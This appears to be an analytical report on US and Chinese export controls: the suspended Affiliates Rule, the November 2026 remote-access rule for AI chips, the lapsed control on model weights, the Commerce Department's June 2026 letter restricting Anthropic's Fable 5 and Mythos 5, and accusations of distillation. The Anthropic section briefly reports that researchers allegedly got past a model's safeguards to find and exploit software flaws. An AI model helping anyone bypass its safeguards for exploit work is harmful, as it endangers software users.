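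On 30 September, the day after the rule took effect, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to gain powers over Nexperia's decisions. A court in Amsterdam then suspended the company's Chinese chief executive. The government said it feared the loss of technology and production to China. Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace the chief executive to be exempted from the coming restrictions. The Dutch had their own worries about how he ran the company, so the rule was probably not the only reason for the intervention.

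China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which package about 70 percent of the chips it makes in Europe. Carmakers soon ran short of the Dutch company's cheap chips, and Honda cut production in North America. The rule contributed to this shortage, though it was meant to stop American goods from reaching listed Chinese companies.

On 9 October China announced new controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in the magnets of electric motors and guided missiles. China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. From December, foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. China was following the American practice of controlling goods made abroad. It also adopted a 50 percent rule, under which it would in principle refuse licences for companies on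 its own lists and for subsidiaries at least half owned by those companies.

Chinese officials complained about the Affiliates Rule while defending the new controls. But controls this detailed probably took longer to write than the ten days that had passed since the rule, and China had already restricted some rare earths in April during a dispute over tariffs. The American rule may have affected the timing of the new controls more than their content.

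### The truce and its extensions

President Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods, then met President Xi in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The United States agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year, and China agreed to suspend its controls of 9 October. According to National Law Review's *BIS Issues One Year Suspension Affiliates Rule Expansion*, China also promised general licences to export rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers. After the meeting, China began to exempt some Nexperia shipments from its ban, and on 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order.

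Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the suspension of the rule in a television interview before BIS had published anything, as ArentFox Schiff's *Was It a Bird, Was It a Plane?* (2025) recounts. The suspension took effect on 10 November, when the rule had been in force for six weeks. That was too short to show whether the rule reduced diversion, especially since some sales could continue under the temporary licence.

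Washington suspended the rule in return for concessions from China, but Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of New Affiliates Rule* notes that the suspension applies to listed companies everywhere. A Turkish subsidiary of a listed Russian company could therefore buy ordinary American goods again, unless another rule or the Treasury's sanctions prevented it.

In September 2026 the two governments extended the truce by two months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. BIS had not yet considered the public comments on the rule and did not indicate whether it would change the 50 percent threshold. The rule will take effect again when the suspension ends unless BIS acts again.

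### China's lists of foreign companies

China also keeps an unreliable entity list, which can go much further than its export control list by barring a foreign company from trade with China and from new investment there. The first companies China put on this list, in 2023, were Lockheed Martin and a missile-making arm of Raytheon, which had sold weapons to Taiwan.

In April 2025, during the tariff dispute, China added 16 American companies and other bodies to its export control list and 11 to its unreliable entity list. It later suspended both measures as part of the truce. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) and Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026), both from Chinese state media, report that the commerce ministry extended the suspensions from 10 November.

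China also has a country-wide restriction on exports of certain minerals to the United States. In December 2024 it said it would generally refuse licences for dual-use goods related to gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials. UA.News' *China extends US export restriction suspension until January 27* (2026) reports that China has extended its suspension of this measure too.

| Chinese measure | Whom it restricts | Rule when in force | Suspended until |
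|---|---|---|---|
| Export control list | 16 American parties added in April 2025 | No exports of dual-use goods to them | About 10 January 2027 |
| Unreliable entity list | 11 American companies added in April 2025 | No trade with China or new investment there | About 10 January 2027 |
| Curbs on gallium and related materials | All buyers in the United States | Licences generally refused | 27 January 2027 |

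The dates match the American ones closely, but the concessions are not equal. When BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule, the subsidiaries could go back to buying ordinary goods without a licence. China lifted its ban on supplying the 16 American parties, but Chinese exporters still have to apply to the commerce ministry before they supply them, and the ministry decides each case and can refuse.

Beijing has also kept open the possibility of new restrictions. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry considered the American chip rules of November 2026 a breach of the two leaders' understandings and threatened unspecified countermeasures. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at a summit in Florida in December, a few weeks before the suspension of the Affiliates Rule ends.

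### Does the duty to investigate still apply?

Lawyers disagree about whether exporters must still follow Red Flag 29. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises that the duty continues despite the suspension. ArentFox Schiff had raised that possibility a year earlier because of the numbering in the first suspension notice. The notice listed by number the instructions that would restore the rule in November 2026, and the numbers went up to 29, although the original rule had only 17 instructions. When those numbers were matched to the original instructions, Red Flag 29 seemed to remain in force.

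The rest of the notice contradicts that reading. In *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stayed the rule's amendments to five parts of the EAR and wrote that it was suspending "all changes" the rule had made. Red Flag 29 was one of those changes, and it is in Part 732, the first of the five parts. The puzzling numbers refer to instructions that should be in the suspension notice but are not, so they were probably left over from an earlier draft.

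A note under the list of red flags in the Bureau of Industry and Security's copy of *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* confirms that the suspension covers Red Flag 29. The November 2026 extension again includes Part 732, so the duty in Red Flag 29 is suspended until 10 January 2027.

Exporters still have to look into other warning signs. Red Flag 24, for example, applies when a new customer shares senior managers with a listed company, particularly if the supplier used to sell that company similar goods. Red Flag 25 applies when a new customer asks for something designed for a company that is now listed. A supplier also cannot sell to a subsidiary knowing the goods will go to its listed parent. The Treasury's 50 percent rule still applies in full to companies and people under the Treasury's own sanctions.

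### What the rule would gain, and at what cost

The Affiliates Rule would work best against large companies that own their subsidiaries openly. BIS would no longer need to find and list each subsidiary, and a company could not escape a listing by registering a new one. The rule would do much less against a trader like Li Fangwei, who registered front companies in the names of relatives. It would have prevented Sophgo's order at TSMC only if a listed company had owned at least half of Sophgo. An investigator who can prove hidden ownership usually has enough evidence to list the company by name.

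Exporters still face costs when BIS suspends the rule. A company signing a three-year supply contract has to consider what happens if its customer becomes restricted in January. ArentFox Schiff advised clients who had bought expensive screening software to keep it and use the suspension as a trial period. National Law Review expects the rule to remain a negotiating tool. Exporters may keep paying for checks while the subsidiaries covered by the rule continue to buy.

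It is harder to judge whether Washington made a good bargain. The rule helped it obtain relief from the rare-earth controls, but China had imposed those controls after the rule took effect, so on this point the exchange mostly returned both sides to their September positions. China also learned that threatening the supply of magnets could get an American control suspended within weeks. A narrower rule, such as one covering subsidiaries only for goods on the Commerce Control List, might have been easier to keep. It would have spared the fan wholesaler and still covered most of the technology that BIS had reason to worry about.

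## Renting AI chips through foreign data centres

American rules stopped Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips, but those companies could still rent them. A developer in Beijing could open an account with a data centre in Malaysia, send its data and code over the internet, and download a trained model a few weeks later, while the chips stayed in Malaysia. This is called remote access, and until November 2026 it was unclear whether American export controls covered it.

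### A service with no shipment

The EAR apply to items exported from the United States, reexported from one foreign country to another, or transferred within a foreign country. An item can be a physical product, software or technical know-how. A company that rents out computing power keeps the item and sells its use. BIS used to advise that this service was outside the EAR because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes that advice as widely cited.

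The headquarters test of October 2023 covered chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. This clearly included chips for a Malaysian data centre owned by a Chinese company, but it was much less clear whether it included chips for a Malaysian-owned data centre with Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that BIS had not specified whether "for an entity" included selling computing power to that entity, and companies went on renting chips.

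Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, out of proportion to the size of their economies. A boom in renting chips to Chinese customers could explain this, but so could smuggling, and import figures cannot show the difference.

Estimates of how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad are rough. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel called ByteDance a top customer of the American cloud companies Oracle and Google. He also said Malaysia was adding around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of the new capacity was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. These spoken estimates are almost two years old and do not include the number of chips rented.

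### Earlier attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would have helped officials learn who was renting, without forbidding anyone to rent. The Biden administration left office without making it final.

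The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licence requirement that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would also have restricted the export of some trained models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced its AI Diffusion Rule with guidance for the time being. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a policy statement on training AI models for companies from China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Exporters had to treat a data centre's request for chips for such training as a warning sign, because the model might help with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS could add a foreign company to the Entity List for training a model with those possible uses.

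The statement gave BIS a way to threaten data centres, but their operators could not easily tell what would lead to a listing. The statement set no limit on computing power, and a listing also depended on what a model might later do, which operators are badly placed to judge.

BIS took two narrower measures in 2026, neither of which affected Chinese companies that rented chips from foreign owners. The January licensing rule for the H200 (Federal Register, 2026) required Chinese buyers to screen their own customers so that unauthorised parties could not use the chips remotely. On 31 May BIS confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed a licence to buy advanced chips. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), a gap in enforcement might have let these subsidiaries buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence, though Trump administration officials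 disputed that the gap had existed.

Congress has considered a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend the Commerce Department's authority to remote use of controlled technology through cloud services. The bill has had some support from both parties, and BIS had lobbied for it, but it had not become law, according to WilmerHale's note of 18 November 2026. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January.

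### What is known about Megaspeed

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, after trouble inspecting its shipments, and BIS later listed the company. The claim that Megaspeed diverted chips to China is still only an allegation.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) adds a second-hand report from TechCrunch linking Megaspeed to an alleged Chinese spy in the scandal that led Huang to resign briefly. Huang disputes that the person worked for China.

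Where the chips went matters a great deal legally. Sending them to China without a licence has been illegal since 2022. If they stayed in Southeast Asia and Chinese companies rented them, Megaspeed was in a business that many people thought was lawful until November 2026. An inspector could check whether the chips were still in their racks, but that would not show who was using them.

### The 12 million threshold

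BIS announced its rule on remote access on 15 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) makes a point of attributing the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule at all. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI, under an executive order.)

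The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to certain data centres outside the United States. The requirement applies if the supplier knows that the data centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Restricted companies are those that the headquarters test assigns to Macau or to one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS will decide applications case by case.

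Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' TPPs. The limit is 12,000,000 and an H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, so a data centre can rent up to 757 H100s to Chinese companies without triggering the requirement. National Law Review calculated the equivalent limits for other hardware.

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
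| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

The threshold is a small amount of computing power by industry standards. A server with eight H100s draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so the 95 servers needed to cross it draw about one megawatt before cooling. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit.

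The limit still leaves room for serious work. DeepSeek trained on 2,048 H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s and total about 32 million TPP. A company with 757 rented H100s could do the same training run, but it would take nearly three times as long. Because the limit is fixed in TPP, it will allow fewer chips as chips get faster.

### Linked sites and customers' customers

An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting its chips between buildings. Suppose a company has 400 H100s for Chinese customers at one site in Malaysia and 400 at another in Indonesia. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP. If a network lets the two sites share work as a single pool, BIS treats them as "linked data centres" and adds their TPP together. The total is about 12.7 million, so new chips for either site need a licence.

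The limit also seems to apply to the combined use of a data centre by all restricted companies, since the rule refers to access for "companies". On that reading, two Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would put the operator over the limit. Some law firms' summaries refer to a single company instead, so operators may want BIS to confirm which reading is correct.

A Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators, giving it 3,500 chips without any operator exceeding the threshold. It would be difficult to use them all for one training run, because distant sites exchange data too slowly and connecting the sites might make them count as linked. But the arrangement would suit inference, because each site can answer users' requests by itself.

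The rule also covers work done through intermediaries. If a Singaporean firm with no Chinese owners rents 800 H100s to train a model for a Chinese company, the data centre is providing computing power "for" the Chinese company. According to Holland & Knight, the rule's explanatory text extends this to customers that merely provide models to restricted companies. Read literally, that text could include a European AI developer that rents chips in Norway and has a customer in Shanghai. It does not rule out requiring an application for every such case, though BIS is unlikely to want that.

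### Chips that are already installed

Unlike most export controls, this one also applies after the goods have left the exporting country. If a data centre installs chips for a local bank and later rents them to Chinese companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, which requires a licence. The owner or operator usually needs to obtain it, even if it had nothing to do with the original import. WilmerHale notes that data centres run by American companies are not exempt.

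Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS did not define "significant", though lawyers assume it means more than 12 million TPP. It also did not explain what happens to an operator that applies in time and gets no answer, and Legal 500 expects companies to ask about this. The public can comment until 19 January, so any clarification may come very late.

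BIS also reinterpreted its older rule. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now maintains that the phrase "for an entity" has covered remote users since 2023, if a Chinese company was the main user of a data centre, with more than half of its computing power. It advised companies that had broken the requirement to report themselves. The majority-use test has no minimum size, so a data centre far below the new threshold can still fail it.

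| H100s in the data centre | H100s rented to one Chinese company | Over 12 million TPP? | Over half of the computing power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 400 | No | No |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | Yes | No |

Only the operator in the second row passes both tests. The operator in the first row may have the most reason to be annoyed, because BIS is telling it that an ordinary rental contract may have involved a violation for up to three years.

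### Who has to ask whom

A supplier is responsible only if it has "knowledge", which under the EAR includes being aware that a forbidden use is highly probable. To show that it had no knowledge, a supplier must collect information on how the data centre checks its customers. Those checks must cover direct or indirect ownership and control by people or companies from the restricted countries, partly so that a Chinese company cannot avoid the controls by spinning off a subsidiary. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt.

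This resembles the duty to investigate in the suspended Affiliates Rule, though the supplier must look one step further, to its customer's customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle suppliers or operators to the information they now need. When a sale requires no licence, the supplier must also tell the buyer that later rentals above the threshold to restricted companies would require one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the notice must make clear who would have to apply.

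The only exemption is for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content to users. Online shops and social media companies can rent as many chips as they like for systems that do only this, provided the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software falls outside the exemption.

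BIS reasoned that recommender systems do not pose the same security threat. That is sensible for the software, but the chips are the same. A company that rents 5,000 H100s to recommend videos could switch them overnight to training a language model, and the report to BIS would not reveal it. The exemption therefore relies on the operator to notice the switch.

### The five countries and the United Arab Emirates

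The rule also requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS will consider how well each country controls its own exports and how far it cooperates with American enforcement. The Commerce Department can add other countries.

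Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt, as long as the supplier sends BIS a monthly report listing the parties, their parents, the destination, and the type and number of chips. An American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The American company still needs a licence if it plans to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers.

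The United Arab Emirates gets better terms. Holland & Knight lists it among the places with a new licence requirement, but Legal 500 explains that the rule preserves favourable treatment dating from July 2026. Most shipments need a licence, but BIS reviews applications with a presumption of approval. A shipment needs no licence if the recipient and all the end users are on a list of approved companies. The limit on renting to Chinese companies also applies in the UAE.

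BIS also tightened its controls on chip foundries. Since the Sophgo affair, foundries have had to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip. The new rule gives them fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the designer comes from a restricted country or one of the five. It requires a licence anywhere in the world for certain AI chips whose designers lack the right status. Holland & Knight says Israeli designers cannot qualify as "authorized", so those without separate approval face immediate disruption. The new rule also formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

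### A country rule that uses listing as a threat

The November rule sorts customers by country, like a country-wide control. A Chinese university and a Chinese missile institute both count towards the 12 million, and BIS does not have to identify either in advance. But the data centre has to sort the customers, and it may be in a country where American officials have no right to inspect its records.

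BIS can threaten a data centre operator's supply of chips to make it cooperate. Under the rule, companies involved in evasion may be put on the Entity List or temporarily barred from receiving American exports. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or wider licence requirements. These threats are strong because a data centre needs new chips every few years to stay competitive, but they are weaker against an operator that plans to make its money from one set of chips and then close.

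Megaspeed's listing came four days after the rule took effect. Whatever the reasons for the timing, other cloud companies in Singapore will have noticed.

### How renting differs from shipping

Officials could see renting chips as easier to control than selling them, because the chips stay with a company that has an address, a power connection and assets it could lose.

| | Shipping chips | Renting chips |
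|---|---|---|
| Can anyone identify the recipient? | The seller checks the buyer, who may resell | The operator has an account and a payment record, possibly in the name of a front company |
| Can anyone measure the quantity? | Invoices show the number of chips sold | The operator can meter use hour by hour, but a customer may have several operators |
| Can anyone cut off the supply later? | Hardly ever, once the chips have arrived | Yes, by closing the account |
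| Can anyone see the use? | Rarely | Partly, from running times and network traffic, but often not the customer's code or data |

The biggest difference between renting chips and owning them is how easily supply can be cut off. If BIS lists a customer, an operator in Malaysia can end the rental in minutes, but nobody can recall an H200 that is already in a Beijing laboratory. A government worried about a future crisis might therefore prefer Chinese companies to rent chips abroad rather than own them. However, ending a rental does not recover the models a company has already trained and downloaded, which it can use without the data centre that produced them.

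The other advantages depend heavily on the operator. It has the payment records and usage logs, but it earns its income from the customer it is supposed to monitor. A chip supplier sees only what the operator chooses to pass on. BIS can count chips in a warehouse if the host country lets it in, but it would need detailed records to establish that a Chinese company had rented 700 chips rather than 800.

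### Objections to the rule

Lawyers who advise cloud and chip companies have focused on whether BIS has the power to issue the rule. WilmerHale doubts that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers every part of it, since BIS had said that computing services were outside its rules and then supported a bill to bring them in. BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". It has a reasonable argument for new shipments, because export law has long restricted what buyers may do with American goods. The EAR already count a change in an item's end use as a transfer within a country. The argument is weakest for the 90-day requirement, which applies to operators that bought their chips legally and have changed nothing since.

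BIS's claim that the 2023 rule already covered remote users is harder to defend. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's statements about past arrangements "contestable", and National Law Review is openly sarcastic about them. BIS could have told remote users they were covered when it published guidance on the subject in May 2025, but it instead warned about certain kinds of training. A company that reports itself now would be admitting to a violation that BIS might not be able to prove in court.

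Chipmakers stand to lose orders from data centres that depend on Chinese customers. Huang argues that the chip controls hand the market to Chinese competitors, and that argument applies here too, since a Chinese company turned away in Malaysia may rent Huawei's chips at home. Huawei currently cannot make enough chips, and Nvidia has plenty of other customers, but the argument will become stronger if Huawei's output grows.

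Host governments have a different grievance. The five countries face a licence requirement because of what some companies on their territory may have done, and the rule treats their cloud companies less favourably than American ones. Protests from industry and from American partners helped to end the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster, and the new rule is much narrower. The new rule also gives the five governments a reason to tighten their own supervision. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, The Vanguard USA reports. The announcement came shortly before the rule, so the rule cannot have prompted it, though American pressure over diversion may have.

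Supporters in Congress regard the rule as overdue. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, as saying that China had been exploiting such loopholes for years. But the rule leaves a loophole for chips in American data centres. National Law Review points out that it does not apply to them because they have never been exported. A Chinese company that can no longer rent 800 H100s in Malaysia may be able to rent them in Virginia. The proposal of January 2024 would at least have required the cloud company there to identify its customer.

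## Model weights

When a Chinese company trains a model in a rented data centre, it takes away a file of model weights, the numbers learned in training that make the model work. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights, and the download is roughly 700 gigabytes. The file fits on a portable drive, and a good office connection can transfer it in a couple of hours.

Listings and country-wide controls both work best on goods that are scarce and pass through few hands. A listing keeps goods from a company by making suppliers refuse to sell to it, but anyone who has a model's weights can give the company a copy and keep the original. A country-wide control relies on exporters, shippers and customs officers, and weights sent over the internet may bypass all of them. Smuggling one H200 into China delivers one chip, but one copy of a model's weights could supply every laboratory in the country. The laboratories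 would still need chips to run the model, which is the main practical limit on how useful a copy is.

### The January 2025 control

The United States has tried once to control weights as a class of goods. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), created a new classification, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced models and required a licence to send them to any country. BIS reasoned that a hostile government could copy a model's design but could not use it without the weights, and could not train its own weights without thousands of advanced chips. Anyone who holds the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with, say, a biological weapon.

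BIS measured a model's power by the computation used to train it, and set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An H100 can carry out at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed, 20,000 H100s would take nearly five months to reach the threshold. A foreign data centre can now rent at most 757 H100s to Chinese companies without triggering the new licence requirement, and that many would take more than ten years. Training DeepSeek's V3 took around 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold.

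The control did not apply to published weights, because the EAR generally do not cover information that anyone may freely obtain and pass on. Companies such as Meta and DeepSeek publish these "open-weight" models. The exemption also covered modified versions if the extra training used no more than 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or a quarter of the computation needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher.

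BIS also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model, so the threshold could rise. Suppose it would take 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to match the best open-weight model. A closed model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would then need no licence, since a foreign buyer could download something better for free. The best open-weight model could come from any country, so a Chinese developer could have loosened the American control by releasing a strong enough model.

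The rule sorted countries into three groups, with different terms for weights and chips.

| Countries | Weights covered by 4E091 | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No licence for companies based in the group that met security conditions | Generally no licence for companies based in the group |
| Most other countries, including India, Israel and Poland | Presumption of denial, but companies from the first group could keep weights in data centres there | Presumption of approval up to a national quota, with more for approved data centres |
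| Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia | Presumption of denial, with no such exception | Presumption of denial |

The quota for each country in the middle group was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. An American cloud company could get a single approval to build data centres in many countries, but it had to keep at least half of its controlled chips in the United States, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025). It could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside the first group.

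A foreign direct product rule extended the control to weights trained abroad on chips subject to the EAR. A laboratory in Abu Dhabi that had trained a closed model above the threshold on Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a partner in India, even if no American had worked on the model. The rule did not further restrict using a model over a network. BIS wanted foreign customers to benefit from American models while the weights stayed in secure data centres.

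### Why nobody ever needed a licence

The Trump administration dropped enforcement just days before the 15 May 2025 deadline for companies to comply. The November 2026 rule removed 4E091 and the provision on foreign-trained models, as Holland & Knight notes. There is therefore no record of refused licences or blocked transfers to show whether the control would have worked.

BIS's best argument for controlling model weights was that losing one copy would do permanent damage. A terrorist group that obtained an advanced model's weights might keep the model's full abilities indefinitely, and officials could do little to stop further copying. The security conditions would probably have mattered more than the licences, because they would have made developers protect the copies they kept in foreign data centres.

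The Trump administration objected that the rule as a whole burdened American companies and treated friendly countries as second-class. A more specific objection to 4E091 is that developers of closed models already guard their weights closely, as their most valuable property, while the exemptions leave everyone else's weights uncontrolled. *The open weight paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that these exemptions made the control largely symbolic. This slightly overstates the case, because the best closed models can be well ahead of anything published, and those were the models BIS wanted to keep from China. But the essay is right that the rule could not have protected a capability once someone had published a model with it.

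BIS had also considered controlling open-weight models, but decided that "for now" their benefits to small companies and independent researchers outweighed the risks, and promised to keep monitoring them. The Trump administration was more enthusiastic about them. In August 2025 its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, contrasted its policy with the earlier debate in Washington about banning such models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

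### How a model's abilities reach a restricted company

A foreign company can get the use of an American model without ever receiving its weights, and the controls apply differently to each route.

| Route | What listing the company can do | What a country-wide rule can do |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed copy: the developer sends the company the weights | Require a licence, if the weights are subject to the EAR | Require a licence for every recipient in the country, as 4E091 would have done |
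| Paid access: the company uses a model on the developer's servers | Probably little, because BIS has long advised that such use is not an export | Probably little, for the same reason, unless BIS's newer and broader view of its powers prevails |
| Open publication: the company downloads weights that anyone can have | Nothing, because the EAR do not cover published weights | Nothing, unless the government restricts publication itself |
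| Theft: someone steals the weights | Punish a known culprit afterwards by cutting off American goods | Make developers protect foreign copies as a condition of a licence |
| Distillation: the company trains its own model on another model's answers | Punish the company afterwards, without taking back what it learned | Make developers refuse customers from the country, who may buy through someone elsewhere |

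Export law handles licensed copies of model weights best, but this route matters least in practice. The leading American developers earn their money by selling access, and have little reason to give a Chinese customer the whole model. Because thieves do not apply for licences, protection against theft depends mostly on the developer's own security. According to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*, Google's security researchers warned in September 2026 that hackers were increasingly targeting AI companies' models and source code.

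The law is least settled on paid access. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had sold AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon has put all three parent companies on its list of companies with likely ties to the Chinese military, but the list mainly restricts the Pentagon's own purchasing. The sales were legal, and the developers decided for themselves which customers to accept.

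### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

For nearly three weeks in the summer of 2026, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two models from one developer, the San Francisco company Anthropic. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and given a smaller group Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. On 12 June the department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it exported either model or gave any foreigner access, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

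The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes the two powers the department relied on. A 2018 law lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The EAR let BIS tell an exporter that it needs a licence when goods might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

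Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, think it is unprecedented to use a provision about a few countries as the basis for a ban on all foreigners everywhere. They also point to three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS did not treat the use of software over a network as an export. A company that used Fable 5 and had staff in Canada sued on similar grounds.

The facts were also disputed. Press reports said researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards and could use it to discover unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set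 by law. The letter gave no details of the concern, so outsiders have little basis for judging which account is right.

On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5. It then lifted the remaining restrictions, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

The letter named the seller and applied to foreign customers of every nationality, so it was neither a listing nor a country-wide control. It took effect within hours because the models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled, a great advantage over controls on goods that have already left the country. The letter would have achieved nothing if Anthropic had published the weights. Although the measure was aimed at foreigners, hundreds of millions of people, including Americans, lost access to a product.

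### Accusations of distillation

Distillation means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but American AI companies forbid customers to use it to build competing models. A competitor that does so anyway never obtains the original model's weights, and its new model usually reproduces only some of the original's abilities.

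OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of the same practice, and said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports a later Anthropic count of nearly 200 million exchanges.

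The American government endorsed the charge on 8 September. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (the name Zhipu uses abroad). The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also disputed DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training a model, arguing that it left out the value of the data DeepSeek had taken.

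China's embassy in Washington called the accusation a deliberate attack on the country's AI industry. The commerce ministry denied it and said American companies had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. Moonshot told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model had improved because of design changes, not distillation.

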